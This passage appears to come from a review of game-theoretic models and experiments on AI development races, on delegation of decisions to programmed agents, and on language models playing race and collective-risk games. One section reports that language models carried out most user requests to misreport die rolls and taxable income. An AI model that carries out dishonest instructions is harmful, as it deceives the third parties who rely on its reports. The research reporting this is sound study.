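
Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer one more month must make the takeoff before a developer accepts the delay. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff and equals 1.39 when the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving profits later.

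A developer choosing for itself counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, a third of the three developers' combined losses, so it requires a reduction of 0.0075. The chance of beating its rivals to the prize raises the required reduction to about 0.083, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

The contest's share of the extra risk is harder to determine because the two causes reinforce each other, so the answer depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the losses that its own research might cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% over both orders. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69%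 if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

In the calculation that leaves the contest in place, developers that still wanted to win but treated their rivals' losses from a catastrophe as their own would reduce their research share from 50% to 3.1%. This would cut the risk by more than half if all three had the same attitude.

If just one developer adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold either, since each would gain by speeding up again. But the developers in this model choose their research shares once, so they can't threaten to resume racing if somebody breaks the pledge. That threat sustains pacing among the selfish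 developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Extra safety work reduces the risk less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing harder. If every developer raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share that goes to capability research to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%.

If the three developers published every finding immediately, the contest would end and they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because each developer's research would speed up all three and each would therefore weigh the whole risk that its work added. In practice, published findings would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

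The strength of the contest is the least certain part of the calculation. Gan has no measurement of it and sets it at whatever level makes racing developers choose a 50% research share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level produces that share, because impatience and uncounted losses alone would push developers past 50%. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median risk estimates are 5 to 10%, though not for the same scenario. Readers who find such figures more plausible can learn little from the split between contest and shared hazard.

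### When a larger disaster deters nobody

All these models give selfish developers some reason to slow down when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two rivals, either companies or states, are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and brings a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each rival D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

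- for the first to deploy, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the other, −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from the disaster is the same whether a rival goes first or second, so it cancels out when the rival compares the two. Going first is better whenever V is more than I/π, however terrible the disaster. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because rivals there deploy even though they expect to lose from it.

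Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each rival prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. The suicide region is the range between these two values. If D doubles to 200, the upper value rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

Concern for humanity can make a developer deploy even sooner. Suppose it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Going first then seems to reduce the risk to the world, and with D at 100 the prize needs to be worth only 6.25. With D at 200, the developer would go first even for no prize. But each rival may believe its own system is safer, and they can't both be right. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap".

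By the same reasoning, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not end the race. It might convince both rivals that D is larger than they thought, but they would still decide to go first, or decide sooner if each trusted only itself.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that when a developer waits, its rival deploys anyway with the same risk of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study rivals that can still choose whether to race. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can also influence each other, since a rational rival that sees one of them stop may stop too, and the size of the danger then affects their decision. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether restraint by one developer would lead the other to hold back.

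*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, both states pause out of self-interest if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. If losing control would be less bad, the states may need to trust each other before they pause, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races. Both race if they fear losing the race more than disaster, especially when they are nearly level and the winner's advantage is large. A growing fear of AI could therefore help bring about a pause, whereas in Tan's model it has no such effect.

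Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money that it would lose if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be 2D, the disaster's combined cost to both rivals. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still make developers wait longer.

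Sharing the prize, as under the Windfall Clause, reduces the reward for going first. In the example with D at 100, neither rival would deploy too early if the loser received at least 40% of the prize. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to go first.

Tan is less confident about verification. Reliable monitoring could slow the race while both rivals are far from a usable system, because each would know it had time for safety work. But a developer that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out its own unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

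## What people and language models do in experimental AI races

Much of the disagreement between race models comes from different assumptions about how a developer responds when its rival speeds up or holds back. Experiments can show what people do, and whether those who take risks do so because of their disposition or their situation.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran such a race online. They matched participants in anonymous pairs, and each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it would last nine rounds on average. Whoever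 had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned a few points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe could cause a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only if the player won or tied. Choosing it in every round gave such a player a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and choosing it in half the rounds halved that chance. Losers kept their points from each round no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

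Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. These are the points that a player can expect from an average race:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game. At 60%, a player must be about 68% confident that the rival will choose Safe before Safe is the better choice, while at 90%, 3% confidence is enough.

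Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the riskiest version.

### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. They measured this attitude by having each participant pick one of six gambles before the race.

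Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results had surprised them. In that version, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality: 69% of players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics and account for the influence paired players have on each other.

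These results don't show that character is irrelevant. People's choice of gamble measures how willing they are to risk their own money when nobody else is involved, not how generous, trusting or competitive they are. Caution could also lead to either choice in the race, because a cautious player might fear a setback or fear being left with 5.4 points by an Unsafe rival.

### What the players responded to

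After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han used a regression to estimate how much each earlier event in the race multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by eᵇ.

| Earlier event | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
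| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 | below 0.1 |

In a roughly level race, the first coefficient would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65% if the player's own last choice was Safe.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient in the table applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly positive, so players who were ahead were a little more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that ignores these differences shows almost no effect of position.

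Unsafe development moves a player forward faster, so players who prefer it tend to end up in the lead. This could hide some of the effect of falling behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from that of players' preferences.

All three findings are exploratory, which means the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. Anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that are statistically significant by chance, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak support. The response to the rival has stronger support, and it fits earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy their opponent's last move.

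Even that result depends on the method. The researchers preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. With this method, the coefficient for the rival's last choice falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance. One possible reason is that some pairs contained two people who favoured Unsafe. But players who copy each other also end up behaving alike, so this method may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

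A first-round choice may be better evidence of a player's disposition than later choices, because the player hasn't yet seen the rival act. It could also reflect what the player expects of the rival, or a misunderstanding of the rules. Copying the rival can be a disposition too. A player who answers Safe with Safe and Unsafe with Unsafe behaves consistently, but whether they play carefully or recklessly depends on the rival.

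### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. Each of its 100 players follows one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last choice.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last choice.

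From time to time, a player compares its earnings with another's and may switch to that player's strategy. If the two strategies earn f_B and f_A points, the player using B switches to A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where β sets how strongly earnings guide the decision. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

When β is 2, nearly everyone imitates the higher earner. The most common strategy is then Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe choice.

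Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% partly because a player who loses the race doesn't face a setback. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Its expected score is 16.6 points, while a player who chose Unsafe from the start would tie and have an expected score of only 6.8. Coming second wouldn't protect a developer in a race where one developer's disaster harms everyone.

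With β at 2, the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90%, whereas real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to lower β to 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 62% chance of adopting a strategy that earns 50 points more than their current one, compared with 50% if the two strategies earn the same. The fitted model reproduces the broad pattern, but earnings have little influence in it.

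The model is better read as a possible explanation than as further evidence, because the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how people played. It also can't explain any effect of falling behind, because none of its four strategies depends on the players' positions.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Most were small models built for speed and low cost. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, across all three levels of risk:

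| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

People differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5 nano played one of three of these patterns in 95% of cases.

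The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% when the maximum risk was 10% to 54% when it was 90%. GPT-5 nano's rate stayed between 12% and 15% at all risk levels.

GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last choice was much less useful for predicting its next move. The rival's last choice contributed 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of GPT-5.4 nano's moves, compared with 48% for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, which was closest to people in this respect. Race position contributed another 14% for people. Even so, the statistical model predicted individual people's choices with only about 54% accuracy when Safe and Unsafe choices were weighted equally, compared with 50%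 for guessing.

Instructions affected the language models far more than measured risk preferences affected people. People played Unsafe 49% to 62% of the time on average, whichever gamble they had picked. Pham and colleagues gave five of the seven models descriptions of a company executive with a low or high appetite for risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.2 percentage points.

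The researchers measured the people's attitudes but told the models how to behave, so this comparison doesn't show that language models have stronger dispositions than people. It does suggest that whoever writes an agent's instructions could largely determine how it races. In an earlier experiment, Fernández Domingos studied people who delegated their choices to agents.

A model may also choose without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older, smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story told around the game changed the model's choices if P meant Safe but not if Q did, even though the rules were the same.

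The researchers also ran races with more than two companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither result shows the steady rise in danger that the basic race model usually predicts. These races weren't a fair test of that prediction, though, because the payoffs changed with the number of companies and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

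With no description of the executive they were playing, the two models responded differently to falling behind. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4 nano's rates differed by only three percentage points. When GPT-5 nano played a bold executive, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe had put those copies in the lead.

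### From a small game to a company

The experiment with people took about 20 minutes and paid a bonus of at most £5. A company with billions at stake might think harder about the risks, or want to win more. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) offers some evidence from competitors with more to lose. It covers 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters must announce a weight before each attempt, and a heavier weight earns a higher score if they lift it but makes failure more likely.

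Lifters in sixth place announced about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Lifters further down the ranking were more cautious, and those below 17th place took no more risk than the leader. If companies behave similarly, one close behind the leader may take more risks than one far behind. Fudenberg and Koh describe a related equilibrium in their race model, in which the developer that is behind always races, while the leader may pause until its rival catches up.

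Companies are also groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of how groups and individuals behave when their interests partly conflict, in *Beyond the Group Mind*. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups, the same motives that make people defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference was larger when members decided as a group and when the conflict of interest was severe. An experiment with single players may therefore underestimate how competitive companies would be.

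Richer simulations include more of what companies face, but they give the researcher less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible AI futures. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that company and national interests were hard to align. These findings are the facilitators' impressions, and there was no comparison group.

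The online experiment didn't include a condition without a race either. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, which would have tempted some people even without a rival.

The players' risks were also private, since a setback harmed only the winner who suffered it. Playing carefully could not protect anyone else, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether concern for humanity would make a developer more careful.

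The players also could not talk to each other or make agreements. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe, so both could gain from agreeing to choose Safe. But each would be tempted to break the agreement with a single Unsafe choice, so a promise alone might not have been enough. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should let players make commitments, monitor each other or agree to slow down together.

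## Whether people build their own intentions into the agents they program

Players in the online race could react each round to what their rival had just done, but someone who programs an agent has to make every decision before play begins. People often choose differently for an agent than they would if they were playing themselves, so a kind person may not program a kind agent. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes the agents fairer or more selfish.

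### Deciding before the game begins

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, compared people who bargained directly with people who set up a computer agent to bargain for them. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum with a responder, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. The impunity game is the same, except that a proposer whose offer fails still keeps the rest of the sum. The participants believed they were playing against other people or other people's agents, but they always faced a script.

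In the first experiment, 197 proposers each had 20 lottery tickets to share. Those who programmed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average across the two games, and those who played directly offered 6.4. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Proposers also offered less to somebody else's agent (6.3 tickets) than to a person (7.3). If the two effects add up, they roughly cancel out when both sides use agents.

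The effect on responders was larger. In the second experiment, 198 people received an offer of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who played directly accepted it 62% of the time. Others had filled in a table beforehand telling their agent whether to accept each possible offer, and their agents accepted it 39% of the time. De Melo and colleagues count rejecting an unfair offer as fairness because it upholds the norm of an equal split, though in the ultimatum game it also leaves both players with nothing.

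A third experiment with 300 people tested whether the agent itself made the difference. Some participants recorded their decisions in advance in the same kind of table, but with no agent involved. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% for people with agents and 60% for people who played directly. Deciding in advance was evidently enough to make people accept fewer unfair offers. de Melo and colleagues suggest that people who must plan for every possible situation think more broadly and look for a rule that covers all of them, such as the social norm of an equal split.

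In the fourth experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who conceded very little. Only 23% of sellers who used agents reached an agreement, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. Their final demands were also higher, at 484 points out of a possible 760, versus 307. The researchers interpret this as firmness towards an unfair opponent, but the sellers didn't know what the terms were worth to the buyer, so they couldn't tell what a fair deal would be. An agent like this could look greedy to the other side, and two of them might struggle to agree.

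The same team then studied a social dilemma in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) and found that people programmed self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 people played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each person chose ten times whether to turn on the air conditioning in a stopped car, which was comfortable but wasted energy. Those who programmed their choices in advance left it off more often than those who decided in the moment.

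In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to think AI representatives might make people more selfish, the opposite of what they found. Their explanation is that selfish short-term rewards are less prominent in people's minds when they program a machine. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game and also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

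Programming an agent made people more cooperative than they would otherwise have been, and this effect did not depend on how selfish or generous they said they were. Selfish and generous people may still have written different programs. An agent's cooperation therefore depends partly on how its programmer had to make the decision, as well as on the programmer's character.

People may make a similar effort when an AI system learns by watching them. Treiman, Ho and Kool report in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people gave up rewards in the ultimatum game to teach an AI to be fair.

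### Agents that must reach a target together

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that is closer to a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

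When all six pay 2 units a round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20. A player who pays nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference. If nobody pays, each player keeps only 4 on average.

Some groups played directly. In others, each participant picked one of five ready-made agents. The researchers labelled these only with letters so that no name would suggest which was fair. One agent always paid 0 units, one always paid 2 and one always paid 4. The fourth paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had paid 10 or more. In other groups, people configured their own agents by choosing a first payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the others' total was above, below or equal to that threshold. Mixed groups combined three people with three agents from successful groups of configured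 agents.

| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people configured | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Compared with the predictions of a model of direct play, people less often picked the agent that never paid and more often picked the agent that always paid 4. Among the 48 people who configured an agent, 31% had it pay 2 units every time, 41% had it make up for what others failed to pay, and 8% had it pay nothing.

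Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device. Players who see others paying too little may feel betrayed and stop paying, or may be tempted to leave the paying to others. A programmer can't act on either feeling once the game has started. This kind of commitment differs from the conditional promises that could help developers in a race, because the other players don't see the agent's program beforehand and so can't respond to the commitment itself.

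The number of groups is very small. The 66.7% success rate for people playing directly is 8 of 12 groups, and two more successes would have raised it to 83%. Of the 23 groups that used either kind of delegation, 20 succeeded. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, shows that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if delegation had no effect. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play directly or through agents.

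A 2021 preprint by Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, reports the same success rates and explains that COVID-19 prevented further sessions with configured agents and mixed groups. The published version adds that earnings varied more between people when agents were involved, so some groups may have succeeded because a few members paid much more than their share.

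Much the same team later ran a larger experiment, and this time delegation did not help groups succeed. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 115 groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of losing everything. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target, but only 42 of the 71 groups of agents did. The gap was statistically significant when players could contribute any whole number of units from 0 to 4, but success rates were similar when they could contribute only 0, 2 or 4.

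The agents' failures don't seem to reflect selfish programming. People with agents contributed something in more of the rounds than direct players did. When the choices were 0, 2 or 4 units, their groups collected almost 92 units on average, well above the target. But some groups collected far too much and others too little, because nobody could adjust an agent during the game. Direct players could watch the account and make up a shortfall in the last rounds.

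Terrucha and colleagues then had the same groups play an unannounced second game, which showed how people reacted to failure. People whose agents had failed in the first game programmed them to pay more in the second. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed collected less in the second game than those that had succeeded. The researchers suspect that people who delegate see a low payment as a mistake rather than a betrayal, partly because they could see between games how the others had programmed their agents.

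Direct players who gave up may have been acting rationally. At a 50% risk, a player in a group where nobody pays can expect to keep 20 units, the same as a player who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds. The 2022 experiment used a 90% risk and groups of six, which gave people a much stronger reason to reach the target, so the larger study doesn't directly refute its findings. But the larger study does show that people can put a cooperative intention into an agent and still get a worse result than if they had played directly.

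### When people make their agents more selfish

Other researchers have found that people build agents more selfish than themselves. These researchers were studying "peer-designed agents", programs that people write to stand in for them, often so that researchers can test a market or a negotiation without recruiting participants each time. Such tests only work if the agents behave as their programmers would.

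In their review of this work, de Melo and colleagues report that Barbara Grosz and others (2004) found that people demanded more in a negotiation game when they acted through an agent. Avshalom Elmalech, David Sarne and Noa Agmon (2014) found that people who programmed an agent made decisions closer to those of the rational player in game theory. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, this made the agents more selfish in this setting. Other studies in the review, including one that simulated parking, found no difference between people and their agents.

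Some of this disagreement may be about what to call the same behaviour. The agents in de Melo's phone negotiation were also more demanding, but the researchers described them as fair because they faced an unfair buyer. The same demands would look selfish against a reasonable buyer.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, which they instructed by writing a rule for what to report after each possible roll, choosing a set of honest or dishonest examples to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

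| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal | about 15% |

These results come from 597 people, and a second study in which people could choose whether to use the machine had nearly identical results. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as morally dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine, without plainly ordering a lie as they would by writing a rule to report a die roll of 1 as a 6.

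The table may exaggerate the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time, about the same as the observed rate. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. Across the die task and a similar one about declaring taxable income, human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% of such requests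 in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

A machine was therefore much more likely than a person to carry out someone else's dishonest intention. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did not stop most of the cheating on the die task by three of the four. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions.

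### What the interface might explain

Differences in how people instructed their agents could explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. De Melo's responders had to mark each possible offer as acceptable or not, and people configuring an agent for the collective-risk game had to enter what it would pay in each case, so anyone who wanted a selfish agent had to specify the selfish act. People using the dial could ask for the money gained by cheating without mentioning cheating.

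Köbis and colleagues describe ride-sharing algorithms that were set to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate, which artificially triggered higher prices. A manager could have set that goal without knowing how the algorithms would pursue it or deciding to mislead anybody.

But the interface can't explain everything, because people who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls were still less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves. Honesty also had almost no room to rise, since 95% were honest without a machine. Direct players in the ultimatum and impunity games offered only about a third of their tickets, so their agents had plenty of room to be fairer. The kind of norm may matter too, since an equal split is an obvious rule to give an agent that shares tickets or pays towards a target, whereas someone who programs a negotiator may think mainly about how to win.

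None of these experiments tried several interfaces across several games, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by letting proposers in the ultimatum game set a dial between fairness and profit instead of entering an exact offer. If the hypothesis is right, AI developers have reason to worry, because training on examples and rewarding success at a goal are closer to the two interfaces with the most cheating than to the one with explicit rules.

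### Do language models adapt as people's agents did?

A language model can play without instructions for each case, so some of its behaviour comes from its training rather than its user. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put five models into the same collective-risk game, with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120. They varied the chance of losing everything from 0% to 100%. A group does best on average by contributing nothing when that chance is below 50%, and by reaching the target exactly when it is above 50%.

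In groups of identical copies, four of the models contributed roughly the fair share of 20 units at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

A very cautious player might pay 20 units even when the risk is low, so the clearest test is the game with no risk, where a payment loses the player money and helps nobody. The table shows the average payment in that game under the ordinary prompt and under one stating plainly that only the model's own final cash mattered. The last column shows the average across all risk levels under the ordinary prompt.

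| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told only its own cash mattered | Games that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Plain wording alone made little difference, so the user's stated selfish goal seems to be what reduced the payments. But most models still didn't take the risk into account. At a 10% risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 units, although a selfish player would expect to keep more by paying nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk.

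This was not always because the models couldn't work out what paid best. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which of two strategies would earn more, three of the five mostly gave the right answer at each risk level, yet their payments hardly changed.

The models responded to the other players. When their partners followed fixed rules, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while risk accounted for at most 5%. But some responses made little sense. When its five partners never contributed, Qwen3-235B still contributed about 30 units towards a target it could not reach alone, including 12 units after low earlier contributions had made the target unreachable.

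The agents that people programmed also reacted to others. Of the 284 people who set up an agent in Terrucha's experiment, only 16 had it pay the same amount whatever happened. We can't compare how people's agents and language models respond to risk, because each delegation experiment used a single risk level. People revised their agents after a failure, but nobody gave the language models a second game to learn from.

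Like Terrucha's agents, the models could fail through small errors. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round until the last round, when it contributed nothing, so its groups almost always fell short. Five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target on their own, but with one copy of Qwen3-235B they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Models that contributed more than their share could make up for its missing contribution.

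The study covers one model from each of five developers, mostly with ten games per condition, and tests only one wording of the selfish goal. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might deploy in large numbers, and used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning.

They also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever model earned more. Within a group, the player that pays least earns most. In a population of six agents, Qwen3-235B therefore became the most common. At 90% risk, the expected success rate was 47%, compared with 76% for models picked at random. When 30 agents mixed freely between groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its fair share, did best at moderate and high risk.

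## Which instructed attitudes succeed when agents compete

Even if a kind programmer produces a kind agent, people may abandon it for agents that earn more. Users can switch to another company's agent or tell their own to be tougher, and developers can copy whatever sells. So the attitudes that become common depend both on what programmers intended and on how well each attitude performs against the others.

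### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ranked the programs by their average score. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. In the second, entrants didn't know how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final round.

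Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat programs get 3 points each in every round. Against a program that always defects, tit for tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later one. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won the tournaments because both players scored well in so many of its matches.

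Axelrod argued that tit for tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to outdo its opponent, and is simple. Later work supports much of this, but only under conditions like those of his tournaments.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some entries make random choices. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could have produced another winner in Axelrod's tournament.

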